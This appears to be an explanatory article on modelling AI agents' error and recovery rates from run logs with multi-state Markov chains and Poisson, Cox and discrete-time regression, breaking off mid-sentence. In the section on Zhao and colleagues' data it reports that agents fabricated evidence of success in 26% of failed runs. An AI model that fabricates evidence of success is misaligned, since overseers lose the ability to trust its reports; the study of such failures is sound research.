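# Regression on error and recovery rates across AI agent models, scaffolds and task types

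## Error rates, recovery rates and what a pass rate hides

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or clicking through web pages. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next. On all but the shortest tasks, it makes errors and corrects some of them. An analyst can estimate its error and recovery rates from the records of its runs. Regression on error and recovery rates relates these rates to the model, the software around it, its tools and the kind of task. The methods come from event-history analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study when patients fall ill, recover and die.

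Most published results about agents use a simpler measure, the pass rate, which is the share of runs that end in success. It is easy to compute, and most users care about how a run ends. But two agents with the same pass rate can have quite different error and recovery rates, and the difference starts to matter when the software, the step budget or the tasks change.

### Agents, runs and errors

The vocabulary for AI agents is new, and people use it loosely. The *model* is the language model alone, which answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. The *scaffold* is the software that turns the model into an agent. It supplies instructions and tools, carries out the actions the model requests, manages what the model sees, returns error messages and decides when to stop. Another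 common name for it is *harness*. Hugging Face distinguishes the two (scaffolding is what the model works from, and the harness is the loop that runs it) but grants that products such as Claude Code use "harness" for everything except the model. One term is enough here because estimating rates doesn't require the distinction.

An *agent* is one model in one scaffold with one set of tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. The scaffold can have a large effect on the pass rate. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected runs of seven models in three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. GPT-5 passed 34% of its runs in one scaffold and 45% in another.

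A *trajectory* is the ordered record of what an agent did and saw during one attempt at a task. It consists of *steps*, which Zhao and colleagues define as single turns, each with one piece of reasoning and one action. They reserve "error" for a problem at some step and "failure" for the final outcome. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different definition from dependable computing, in which an error is a deviation in the system's *state*. This definition suits the study of rates better because a state has a duration, so an error enters at one step and stays until something removes it.

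In two real runs, the agents each made a mistake within their first three steps, but what followed differed. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was looking up a flight on Delta's website. At step 3 it selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it typed the airport code there. It noticed the problem at step 5 and reopened the site at step 8 to resume the query. In the other run, from Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository failed without printing anything. The agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong directory. The first error message appeared at step 23.

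### A chain with four states

A simple model of such runs has four states. An unfinished run is in the *working* state if it has no uncorrected error and in the *error* state if it has at least one. A finished run is in either *success* or *failure*. From working, a run either succeeds, at rate s, or errs, at rate λ. From error, it either returns to working, at rate μ, or fails, at rate δ. The Delta run moved from working to error at step 3 and back at step 8. The repository run moved to error at step 2 and never recovered.

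Medical statisticians have for decades used a model similar to the agent chain, the illness-death model, which Jackson (2023) describes in *Multi-state modelling with R*. It has states for health, illness and death, and sometimes allows recovery from illness. Patients in it can die without first falling ill, whereas runs in the agent chain fail only after an error. The closest published model for agents is a three-state chain by Wang and colleagues, with clean, contaminated and failed execution and no separate state for success. They illustrate it with assumed rather than estimated values, setting the chance of an error at 0.03 per step and the chance that contamination turns into failure at 0.05 per step. Raising the chance of recovery from 0 to 0.25 per step then raises survival to step 100 from about 0.1 to about 0.6. Other accounts either give an agent one constant failure rate, which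 leaves out recovery, or fit a chain to trajectories without relating its transitions to the model or scaffold, as *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) does.

The four rates are *transition intensities*, meaning the expected number of moves from one state to another per unit of time spent in the first state. Jackson defines an intensity strictly as the limit of the probability of the move within a short interval, divided by the interval's length, as that length shrinks to zero. With time counted in steps, λ = 0.05 means an average of one error for every 20 steps of sound work.

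The time spent in the first state is called *exposure*, meaning the time during which a given move could have happened. A working agent has nothing to recover from, so its working steps do not count as exposure to recovery. Suppose an agent's logs hold 120 working steps with 6 errors and 40 error steps with 4 recoveries. The estimate of the error rate λ is 6/120 = 0.05, and the estimate of the recovery rate μ is 4/40 = 0.1. Dividing either count by all 160 steps would give a number that also depends on how the agent's time was split between the two states.

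The chain becomes easy to handle if we add the *Markov assumption*, that what happens next depends only on the present state, and not on how many errors the run has already had or how long the present one has lasted. If the intensities are also constant, the time spent in either unfinished state is exponentially distributed, with a mean of one divided by the total rate of leaving. Real agents probably violate the Markov assumption to some degree. Wang and colleagues cite an older case in which GPT-4's file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time in general but 57.2% of the time after a failed edit, though harder tasks may account for part of that gap.

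### From the rates to the pass rate

The pass rate follows from the four intensities in a few lines. The starting point is a general rule that Jackson states for such models: the chance that the next move goes to a particular state is the intensity of that move divided by the sum of all intensities out of the present state. A working run therefore succeeds before it errs with probability s/(s+λ), and errs first with probability λ/(s+λ). By the same rule, a run in the error state recovers before it fails with probability

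r = μ/(μ+δ).

Here, r is a probability and μ is a rate. An agent may have a high r because it recovers quickly or because its errors take a long time to become fatal.

Now let P be the probability that a working run eventually passes. It can pass without any further error, with probability s/(s+λ). Or it can err, recover, and pass from there. The probability of this second route is λ/(s+λ) times r times P. The last factor is P once more because, under the Markov assumption, a recovered run stands exactly where a fresh run stands. Adding the two routes gives

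P = s/(s+λ) + [λ/(s+λ)] · r · P.

Multiply through by s+λ to get (s+λ)P = s + λrP, and collect the terms in P:

P = s / (s + λ(1 − r)).

This holds when there is no step limit, so that every run goes on until it succeeds or fails. The product λ(1−r) is the rate of errors from which the agent will never recover, and the pass rate depends only on how that product compares with s. The odds of passing make the trade visible:

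P/(1−P) = (s/λ) · (1 + μ/δ).

An agent can double its odds of passing either by halving its error rate or by raising μ/δ from 1 to 3. Both changes produce the same pass rate.

### Two agents with one pass rate

Two agents, A and B, both succeed at rate s = 0.05. Agent A errs once in 20 working steps (λ = 0.05) and recovers from half of its errors (r = 0.5). Agent B errs once in 8 working steps (λ = 0.125) but recovers from four errors in five (r = 0.8). Their rates of unrecovered error, λ(1−r), are equal, at 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for A and 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.025 for B. Both therefore pass 0.05/(0.05 + 0.025), or 66.7%, of their runs.

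If δ is 0.05 for both agents, μ is 0.05 for A and 0.20 for B.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate λ | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Recovery rate μ | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Probability of recovery r | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Pass rate, no step limit | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Average errors per run | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Passing runs that contain a recovered error | 25% | 57% |
| Pass rate after μ halves | 60.0% | 54.5% |
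| Pass rate with a limit of 20 steps | 47.4% | 44.0% |

Both agents also average about 20 steps per run, about 13 working and 7 in error, so average run length does not distinguish them. B's periods of work and error are shorter and more frequent.

The original pass rate of 66.7% doesn't show which agent would lose more if μ fell. Suppose a new scaffold halves μ for both agents, for example by shortening error messages. A's chance of recovery falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and its pass rate falls to 60.0%. B's chance of recovery falls from 4/5 to 2/3, a smaller relative drop, but B has far more errors to recover from, so its pass rate falls to 54.5%. A scaffold that doubled μ would instead favour B, 78.3% to 75.0%, and one that halved λ would put both agents at 80%.

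*GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 150 tasks modelled on missions from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two of them had nearly the same pass rate, 66.4% for GPT-6-Astra and 66.0% for GPT-6.1-Sol. Annotators then marked the first relevant error in a run of each task and checked whether the agent resumed progress within ten decisions. Astra did so after 65.7% of its first errors, compared with 49.3% for Sol.

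The *GTAGym* percentages show that agents with equal pass rates can differ in what happens after an error, but they do not give the agents' error or recovery rates. If the percentages were values of r, and both agents had the same s, the tie would imply that Astra errs about one and a half times as often as Sol per working step. The data do not support that inference, because Chen and colleagues looked only at first errors and counted a case as not recovered when the recording ended too soon to tell. In the single-target shooting tasks, one miss ends the run and leaves no time to recover. The ten-decision window also understates recovery, especially for agents that recover slowly. In the worked example, A would recover within ten steps from only 32% of its errors, against a true r of 50%, while B would recover from 73%, against 80%.

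Measuring errors and recoveries separately can also explain a gap in pass rates. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of business spreadsheet work, compares MiniMax M2.5 with Claude Opus 4.6. On financial models, among tasks where at least one error occurred, MiniMax fixed an error in 47% and Opus in 50%. Yet MiniMax ended with a correct result in 9% of those tasks and Opus in 45%. MiniMax also ran into errors in more tasks, 62–88% depending on the category, against 16–67% for Opus. *SpreadsheetBench 2* attributes MiniMax's poor results to patching the immediate problem when the rest of the solution is already too far off track. In the chain, such a run never left the error state, because other errors remained. A high λ would produce much the same pattern, because a run that recovers can err again, and only step-by-step records could distinguish the two explanations.

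Recovery is common. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. In the chain, that share is λr/(s+λ), which is 25% for agent A and 57% for agent B. The pooled coding agents therefore look more like B.

### Where the chain is too tidy

The four-state chain permits success only from the working state, but real graders also pass some runs with uncorrected errors. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) restarted agents from saved states just after a genuine error. In AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps, 84 of these continuations passed the task's checks, but 40 of the 84 left the original error in place, including some with a duplicate payment. In computer and web tasks, Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from every error and 20.6% of the runs in which they recovered from none,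 a figure that would be zero under the chain.

One way to deal with this is to count as errors only the deviations that would make the grader reject the result, which leaves the chain unchanged but omits the duplicate payment. The other is to add a transition from error to success. If a share a of error spells ends that way, the pass probability becomes (s + λa)/(s + λ(1−r)). The second option seems better whenever the leftover damage matters to somebody.

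A run can also fail without the agent mishandling an error. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of cooperating agents, and found that in 26 of them the model provider's content filter had shut down the coordinating agent, after which the scaffold output a final answer that no agent had written. Such a crash can end a run from either state, so counting it in δ would attribute an infrastructure fault to the agent's handling of errors.

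A scaffold that raises the recovery rate μ may also raise the error rate λ. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, studied a simple recovery operation in which the scaffold queries the environment again and shows the model a fresh observation. They ran each task twice from the same point, with and without the operation. It rescued some runs that would have failed and derailed some that would have passed. The change in the pass rate is the share of runs rescued minus the share derailed, so a small gain may mean that the operation rarely changes the outcome, or that it rescues many runs and derails nearly as many.

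With estimates of λ and μ as well as a pass rate, an analyst can tell whether an agent's weakness is frequent errors or poor recovery, and can forecast what happens when one of the rates changes. GPT-5's 11-point gain between scaffolds could have come from fewer errors, better recovery or a faster route to success, and each would call for different engineering. To find out which it was, and whether the same would hold for another model or kind of work, an analyst has to know how the error rate and the recovery rate each depend on the model, scaffold, tools and task.

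## Turning run logs into a table of transitions and exposure

An agent's log lists actions and outputs but does not mark where errors begin or end. An analyst has to define the states, write a rule for when an error starts and ends, and choose a clock. The analyst then cuts each run into intervals spent in a single state and writes one row for every way each interval could have ended. The rows record how long the run spent in each state and how it left.

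### States and the start of an error

Four states, working, error, success and failure, are enough for most purposes. Listing the permitted moves between them comes before building the table, because those moves determine how many rows each interval needs. If a run can pass with an error still in place, the list also includes a move from error to success. A scaffold crash can be a separate final state or, more simply, the point where observation stops.

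A written rule should define when an error starts, because the first visible sign may come long after the mistake. In the failed coding runs that Zhao and colleagues labelled, the gap was typically about ten steps. Dating errors from the first sign would count those steps as working exposure instead of error exposure, which lowers the estimated error rate λ and raises the estimated recovery rate μ. Dating errors from the mistake usually requires reading the whole run. A monitor given only the run so far identified at best 28.8% of the runs that were already beyond recovery.

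It can also be hard to tell whether a step was a mistake. An agent that opens three wrong files before the right one may be searching sensibly. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests language models as judges of agents' steps and reports that they often confuse exploration with error. On the longest quarter of runs, the judges' accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points, more than their accuracy at judging single steps.

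*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) deals with the ambiguity by making the agent state an intent with each action. The study used GPT-6 Astra to control robots on 12 benchmarks and to judge whether each action achieved its intent. On 400 actions that people had also labelled, the judge was right about the outcome 79% of the time when given the stated intent and 25% without it. But judging actions against their stated intent misses errors in the intent itself. If the task requires key 3 and the agent means to press key 7, pressing key 7 counts as an achieved action. That gap would be serious for coding agents, because acting on a false premise is the most common cause of failure in Zhao and colleagues' data.

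Errors can overlap. If a second error begins before the agent has corrected the first, it adds no new transition, because the run is already in the error state. The run returns to the working state only when no error remains. Repeated failed attempts to repair an error count as part of that error, while a recurrence after a verified recovery counts as a new one, as in the rules of Duan and colleagues.

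### The clock

Steps are easy to count, but how much each one covers depends on the scaffold and the benchmark. In Du and colleagues' robot benchmarks, for example, one action is a single movement command in StationeryBench but a block of low-level commands in UniVTAC.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives an idea of how much this matters. They ran GPT-6.1-Sol on the same 103 game tasks with limits of 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds on how long one action could hold down a key. The table compares the two shorter limits.

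| Average per task | 1-second limit | 0.5-second limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 62.6 | 121.2 | 1.94 |
| Game time (seconds) | 56.9 | 59.7 | 1.05 |
| Output tokens (thousands) | 4.27 | 7.66 | 1.79 |
| Input tokens (millions) | 4.32 | 11.20 | 2.59 |

With the shorter limit, the agent took almost twice as many steps to cover about the same amount of play. If it had made the same number of errors per second, its error rate per step would have nearly halved. Its pass rate rose from 62.1% to 66.3%, so it may also have become somewhat more reliable, but an error rate per step would combine any improvement with the effect of each step covering less play.

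Tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, are a sensible unit of exposure for questions about cost. But measuring errors per token makes wordier models look less error-prone. Total input tokens also grow faster than the number of steps, because the model rereads a longer history at each step. Seconds matter when the environment keeps changing while the agent works, as in a live game.

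Human-equivalent minutes measure how long a skilled person would need for the work. They allow a fair comparison of errors between agents that take small and large steps, if someone can tell how much of the task each agent had finished. They don't work for recoveries, because a stuck agent finishes no work and so accumulates no exposure. Wang and colleagues distinguish the length a task requires from the length of the actual run, since repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into an eighty-operation run. Human-equivalent length describes the task, so it is more useful as a covariate than as the measure of exposure. Within one benchmark and scaffold, steps are the practical choice for exposure, with tokens and seconds in extra columns for a later check.

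### Intervals and rows

If an agent errs at step 5, recovers at step 8 and succeeds at step 12, steps 1 to 5 are working exposure because the agent could have erred at any of them. Steps 6 to 8 are error exposure, and steps 9 to 12 are working exposure again. That gives 9 working steps with one error and 3 error steps with one recovery. The run has three intervals with two possible exits each, so it takes up six rows in the table.

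| State | After step | Up to step | Steps exposed | Possible exit | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0 | 5 | 5 | Error | 1 |
| Working | 0 | 5 | 5 | Success | 0 |
| Error | 5 | 8 | 3 | Working | 1 |
| Error | 5 | 8 | 3 | Failure | 0 |
| Working | 8 | 12 | 4 | Error | 0 |
| Working | 8 | 12 | 4 | Success | 1 |

Each rate is again the total number of moves divided by the total exposure in the rows for that move. Here λ is 1/9, μ is 1/3, s is 1/9 and δ is 0/3. Each interval's steps appear in two rows, but no rate counts them twice, because each rate uses only the rows for its own move. One run is far too little data, but the same sums over a thousand runs give usable estimates.

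If a step limit had stopped this run at step 12 before it succeeded, the last two rows would both have a 0, and their four steps would still count as exposure. Statisticians call such an interval *right-censored*. The benchmark would score the run as a fail, but the agent would not have moved to the failure state. Recording a failure there would make δ depend on the evaluator's choice of step limit.

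*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar table for one event, an agent's first claim, which ends its run. The table has one row per agent per step, and runs that reach step 20 without a claim are right-censored. According to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), handling several kinds of exit only requires adding events that compete at each step and a rule for censoring runs at the budget. Single-step rows give the same totals as interval rows and take more space, but they let a covariate, such as the amount of text in the model's context, change partway through an interval.

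Each row also needs a run identifier and covariates for the model (including its version and reasoning effort), the scaffold, the tools, the task and the task type. Rows for the error state can include the kind of error, since recovery seems to depend on it. Du and colleagues found that the robot agent eventually recovered from 64% of failed grasps but only 36% of failures to align an object with its target. A covariate must describe something that was already true when the interval began. This excludes total run length, because errors can make a run longer.

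### What Zhao and colleagues labelled

The largest labelled set of command-line coding runs comes from Zhao and colleagues, and it has much of what such a table needs. They combined seven models with three scaffolds to make 21 agents, which gives 5,040 possible runs on Terminal-Bench's 240 tasks. Of these, 1,197 ended abnormally or never completed. To compare agents on the same tasks, they kept 1,794 runs across 89 tasks; 610 runs succeeded and 1,184 failed. The models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are no longer current, so the design is now more interesting than the exact figures.

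Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then read each failed run independently and settled every label. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels and was at least 0.94 for the timing of events. Both worked from Claude's draft, which probably raised their agreement.

Each failed run has up to three timestamps. The first marks the *decisive error*, the one that determined the failure, which need not be the first error in the run. The second marks *lock-in*, after which no correct recovery occurred, and the third marks the first observable sign of trouble. The median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for lock-in and about 16 for the first observable sign, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step, though 44% of runs had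 a gap of three or more.

In 58% of failed runs, the decisive error came from misusing information already available, and in 33% from missing knowledge or skill. Most of the rest came from the environment. After lock-in, only 18% of the agents stopped promptly. Another 24% tried to fix the wrong problem, and they used 39% of all post-lock-in steps. In 26% of failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence of success.

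Successful runs differed from failed ones in how agents responded to errors, since 71% of successful runs also contained them. Error signals appeared about equally often in both, but agents acted on at least one signal 92% of the time in successful runs, compared with 37% before lock-in in failed runs.

Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts lasted 12. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents should cap the time they spend on a repair, but the two medians do not establish that. If all errors had the same constant rates of recovery and failure, those that ended in recovery would last as long, on average, as those that ended in failure, because the odds of one outcome over the other would be the same at every age. The gap therefore suggests that the rates change as an error gets older, or that the data include both easy and hard errors. A cap makes sense only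 if the chance of recovery really falls with an error's age. To test this, an analyst needs to know how many errors were still open at each age and how many of those the agent corrected at the next step.

Ending an error interval at the lock-in timestamp would inflate the recovery rate. Suppose an agent recovers from five errors after 5 steps each and never recovers from five others, each of which locks in after 1 step but lasts 20 steps, until the run ends. Counting all error steps gives μ = 5/(25 + 100) = 0.04. Stopping at lock-in gives 5/(25 + 5) = 0.17, because it removes steps only from the errors that were never recovered. But an irreversible action, such as sending a payment to the wrong person, can fairly count as a move to failure, because an annotator can recognise it without knowing how the run ended.

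Leaving out timeouts probably has a similar effect. The agent may well have been stuck in an error when the run timed out, so leaving out the run removes a long error interval from the exposure. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias here. These runs would stay in the table as right-censored.

### Why failed runs alone cannot give an error rate

Zhao and colleagues timestamped only failed runs, marking one decisive error in each. This suits their question of how failures unfold. The decisive error came at step 11.92 on average, but this does not imply an error rate of 0.084 per step, because the average leaves out the steps in successful runs.

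That number is not an error rate, because the labelling assigns exactly one error to each failed run, however often the agent errs. The count omits errors in the roughly 430 successful runs that contained them, and the exposure omits the working steps of all successful runs. The count also omits errors that an agent corrected before failing for another reason.

Agents A and B from the earlier example show how misleading the result can be. Both pass 66.7% of their runs, but A's error rate is 0.05 and B's is 0.125. If annotators marked the decisive error in every failed run, it would fall on average at step 16.7 for A and step 18.7 for B, giving apparent error rates of 0.060 and 0.054. B errs two and a half times as often as A, but its apparent error rate is slightly lower because its failed runs contain more recovered errors, which delay the decisive one.

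Removing the time spent in recovered errors does not help. Both agents then average 13.3 working steps before the decisive error, which gives a rate of 0.075 for each. In the chain, this rate equals s + λ(1−r), the success rate plus the rate of unrecovered errors. The success rate is included because a run can fail only if a fatal error arrives before success. An agent that finishes tasks quickly will therefore have early decisive errors in its failed runs, even if it rarely errs. This may partly explain why the median decisive error in Zhao and colleagues' data is as early as step 7.

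The same selection affects recovery. Wang and colleagues annotated 95 failed runs and recorded, for each, the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. Agents responded to the problem in 34 runs, and no response fully removed the faulty state. μ can still be above zero, because a fault that an agent had fully corrected would not have qualified for the record. Agents evidently did correct some faults. Human labellers had earlier marked a decisive step in 88 of the runs, and in 11 of these Wang and colleagues placed the origin of the failure later than the marked step. Most of those 11 marked steps were real errors that the agents had repaired.

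The analyst can fix this by labeling every error in both successful and failed runs. If that is impractical, a random sample from each group is enough, as long as the runs are weighted to restore the original proportions. A sample of 150 runs from each of Zhao and colleagues' groups would give each failed run a weight of 7.9 and each successful run a weight of 4.1.

### What counts as a recovery

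Studies of agents define recovery quite differently. Wang and colleagues require that the faulty state be gone. Du and colleagues accept either a verified repair or progress by a route that bypasses the problem. Chen and colleagues require that, within ten decisions of the error, the agent either complete the task or make renewed progress for two consecutive steps.

Suppose an agent writes a wrong file at step 5, gets back to useful work at step 8, deletes the file at step 20 and succeeds at step 30. The definition of recovery determines whether the table records it at step 8, 20 or 30.

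| Definition of recovery | Recoveries | Error steps | Working steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress resumed | 1 | 3 | 27 |
| State restored | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| State restored within ten steps, first error only | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| State restored by the end of the run | 1 | Not recorded | Not recorded |

Defining recovery as restored state rather than resumed progress lowers the estimate of μ from 1/3 to 1/15. It also raises the estimate of λ from 1/27 to 1/15, because the same number of errors is divided by fewer working steps. Restored state is the better rule when the leftover effects of an error matter, such as the duplicate payments that remained in some of Dokme and colleagues' passing runs. Resumed progress may be enough when only the final answer counts.

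Counting only recoveries within a time window changes the count, sometimes drastically. Du and colleagues found that the robot agent recovered from 38.9% of 12,163 failed actions within ten further actions, and from 57.7% by the end of the episode. Within ten actions, the agent recovered more often on StationeryBench (31%) than on LIBERO-MAX (18%), but by the end of the episode it had recovered from 32% of failures on StationeryBench and 100% on LIBERO-MAX. An average episode has about 15 actions on StationeryBench and about 100 on LIBERO-MAX, so a ten-action window covers most of an average StationeryBench episode but only about a tenth of a LIBERO-MAX one.

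Using the ten-decision window, Chen and colleagues counted 179 recoveries from 565 first errors, or 31.7%. The window would not distort the recovery rates if the data also included the number of decisions observed after each error, up to recovery, failure or the end of the window. For agent A, 1,000 errors would yield about 316 recoveries over 6,320 error steps, and for agent B about 734 over 3,670. Dividing recoveries by error steps gives the true recovery rates, 0.05 for A and 0.20 for B.

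A percentage also depends on what the study counts as one error. If the robot misses a grasp twice and then succeeds, Du and colleagues count two failures and two recoveries, but the table would have one error interval and one recovery. Their figure of 57.7% rises to 76.2% if only the first failure in each episode counts, and it would fall to 52.9% without the bypasses. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-8B, later recovered from 18.7% of its erroneous steps on tool-use tasks but corrected every error in only 14.2% of the runs with errors.

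Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, compare an agent's steps with a recording of a person completing the same task, for 794 web tasks, instead of judging errors directly. An agent deviates when its step does not match the person's current step, and it recovers when it matches a later one. This is easy to automate, but it counts valid shortcuts as deviations, so it probably overcounts errors. They also compute the share of deviations recovered in each task and average over tasks. If an agent recovers from its only deviation in one task and from 2 of 10 in another, the average is 60%, while the share of all deviations recovered is 3 of 11, or 27%.

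Annotators can record the step at which progress resumed and the step at which the faulty state was gone in separate columns, so they don't have to commit to one definition of recovery. The analyst can then build the table under each definition and check whether the comparison between agents stays the same.

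## Fitting a proportional-intensity model

The table of transitions and exposure gives an error rate and a recovery rate for any group of runs, which is enough to compare two scaffolds that ran the same model on the same tasks. But with seven models, three scaffolds and several kinds of task, most groups would contain only a few events, and we would have to piece together the effect of the scaffold from dozens of separate rates. Regression describes all of these rates with a baseline and one factor for each model, scaffold, tool or task type.

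Without regression, an analyst can only fit a separate chain to each group. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* estimates a chain by counting moves over all steps and adding one to every count, so that no probability is zero. Comparing two scaffolds this way means fitting two chains that share no information, even if the same models ran in both.

### The formula and its coefficients

Jackson (2011), in *Multi-State Models for Panel Data*, writes the intensity of moving from state r to state s as

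q_rs(z) = q_rs0 · exp(β_rs · z).

Here z is the vector of covariates, such as an indicator that is 1 for a new scaffold and 0 for the old one. The baseline q_rs0 is the intensity when every covariate is zero, and β_rs contains one coefficient for each covariate. Each transition has its own coefficients, so a scaffold can affect errors and recoveries differently.

Raising a covariate by one unit multiplies the intensity by exp(β), which is called the intensity ratio, or the hazard ratio in medical papers. Suppose the error rate λ is 0.05 in the old scaffold and the new scaffold has a coefficient of −0.36. The ratio is exp(−0.36) = 0.70, so the error rate in the new scaffold is 0.035. If a weaker model has a ratio of 2, its predicted error rate in the new scaffold is 0.05 × 0.70 × 2 = 0.07. The ratio for a numerical covariate compounds, so a ratio of 1.02 per thousand tokens of context becomes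 1.22 over ten thousand.

The formula assumes that the factor is the same at step 3 as at step 300, which can easily be wrong. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) fitted models of this type to 36,951 turns of adversarial conversation with nine language models and found that its key measures of conversational drift violated the assumption. An analyst should therefore test it before relying on the ratios.

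An intensity ratio for recovery also can't be converted into a change in the probability of recovery without knowing how the intensity of the competing exit changed, because the odds of recovering from an error are μ/δ. If a scaffold doubles μ and leaves δ unchanged, the odds double, and agent B's probability of recovery rises from 0.80 to 0.89. If it doubles both, errors end twice as fast but the agent recovers from the same share of them.

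In medicine, some covariates speed up both good and bad outcomes. *Using Lexis Objects for Multi-State Models in R* (Carstensen and Plummer, 2011) analyses 2,204 bone-marrow transplants. Patients given grafts with the T cells removed recovered their platelets at 1.54 times the rate of other patients, but they also relapsed or died before their platelets recovered at 1.35 times the rate.

### The likelihood for fully logged runs

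Estimating the coefficients requires the likelihood, the probability of the observed data as a function of the unknown rates. With constant rates, the probability that a run is still in error t steps after the error began is exp(−(μ+δ)t). An error interval that ends in recovery after t steps contributes μ · exp(−(μ+δ)t) to the likelihood, and one that ends in failure contributes δ · exp(−(μ+δ)t). If the step limit cuts the interval off, it contributes only the exponential.

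Since exp(−(μ+δ)t) equals exp(−μt) · exp(−δt), each contribution is one factor that contains only μ times another that contains only δ. Over all intervals, with D recoveries in T error steps, the part of the likelihood that involves μ is

L(μ) = μ^D · exp(−μT).

Its logarithm, D log μ − μT, is largest where D/μ = T, so the estimate of μ is D/T, the number of recoveries divided by the number of error steps. In *Multi-State Markov and Hidden Markov Models in Continuous Time*, the manual for his software package msm, Jackson (2024) confirms that this ratio is the exact maximum-likelihood estimate when the transition times are known.

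With covariates, each row i of the table has its own rate, μ_i = μ_0 · exp(β·z_i). If d_i is 1 when the recovery happened and 0 when it did not, the log-likelihood is

Σ [d_i log μ_i − μ_i t_i].

This is almost the formula for a Poisson regression, which most statistical software can fit. A Poisson count d with mean m has log-probability d log m − m − log d!. Setting m = μ_i t_i gives the expression in the sum plus terms that don't involve μ_0 or β, so both formulas reach their maximum at the same coefficients. The regression equation is

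log m = log t_i + log μ_0 + β·z_i.

The term log t_i is an *offset*, a covariate whose coefficient is fixed at 1. The analyst enters the "happened" column as the count and the log of exposure as the offset. The number of moves in an interval can't exceed one, so it doesn't follow a Poisson distribution, but the estimates are the same.

Errors, successes and failures have likelihoods of the same form. If no two likelihoods share a coefficient, the analyst can fit four separate regressions, each on the rows for one type of exit. Splitting an interval into single-step rows doesn't change the likelihood.

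Suppose the same model has run the same tasks in two scaffolds, with these results:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Intensity ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors / working steps | 60 / 1,200 | 42 / 1,200 | 0.70 (0.47 to 1.04) |
| Recoveries / error steps | 40 / 400 | 30 / 500 | 0.60 (0.37 to 0.96) |

The new scaffold seems to reduce errors and slow recovery, although only the confidence interval for the recovery ratio excludes 1. In a comparison of two groups, the standard error of β is √(1/d₁ + 1/d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of events in each group. For errors, this is √(1/60 + 1/42) = 0.20. The formula doesn't include the number of steps, so long logs with few events still give imprecise ratios.

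### When the rate changes over time

A constant baseline is often unrealistic. In the computer-use runs that Duan and colleagues labelled, the median recovery took two steps and the longest took 78. If every open error had the same constant chance of ending at each step, with a median of two steps, the chance of a 78-step recovery would be far below one in a million. So either the recovery rate falls as an error ages, or some errors are much harder to recover from than others. The repair times of Zhao and colleagues also suggested this.

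One remedy is to split the intervals at chosen ages, such as 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps after the error began, and let the Poisson baseline differ between the pieces. A Cox-type model leaves the baseline unspecified. Suppose three errors are still open four steps after they began, one in the new scaffold and two in the old, and one agent then recovers. If θ is the ratio of the new scaffold's recovery intensity to the old one's, the probability that the recovery is in the new scaffold is θ/(θ + 1 + 1). The baseline rate at age four multiplies all three terms, so it cancels. Multiplying such fractions over all recoveries gives a likelihood that contains only the coefficients.

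The analyst has to choose a time scale for the baseline intensity. For errors, steps since the start of the run is a natural choice. For recoveries, time since the error began usually makes more sense. Carstensen and Plummer describe how to add this second time scale, which restarts whenever a run enters the error state.

Cox-type models assume that time is continuous and that no two events happen at exactly the same moment. Agents' steps are whole numbers, and many recoveries come one or two steps after the error, so ties are everywhere. Software can approximate the likelihood when there are ties, but a discrete-time model handles them directly. It uses one row per step and models h, the probability that the move happens at this step given that it has not happened yet. The logistic version is

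log(h/(1−h)) = α_t + β·z,

where α_t is a separate baseline for each step t. In this version exp(β) is an odds ratio, which is close to the intensity ratio only if the move is unlikely at any one step. The complementary log-log version avoids the discrepancy. If the intensity during a step is q, the probability of a move is h = 1 − exp(−q), so −log(1−h) = q and

log(−log(1−h)) = α_t + β·z.

Now exp(β) is exactly the intensity ratio. The odds ratio is almost the same for rare errors but can be much larger for fast recoveries. Doubling an intensity from 0.05 to 0.10 gives an odds ratio of 2.05, while doubling it from 0.5 to 1.0 gives 2.65.

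For agent logs, the discrete-time model with the complementary log-log form is probably the best default, because the data come in steps and the results are intensity ratios. Poisson regression is simpler and much faster on large tables, and its baseline is a rate that an analyst can use directly to forecast pass rates. The Cox-type model is better suited to logs timed in seconds, especially if only the ratios matter. If two exits are both likely within one step, Jackson's manual recommends multinomial logistic regression, which models all possible next states together.

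### Sparse or unreliable labels

All of these methods require the time of each transition. Labelling every step is expensive, so annotators may check only every tenth step. A run can then err and recover between two checks without anyone noticing.

Agent B has an error rate of 0.125 and a recovery rate of 0.20. Leaving success and failure aside, the probability that a working run is in error ten steps later is

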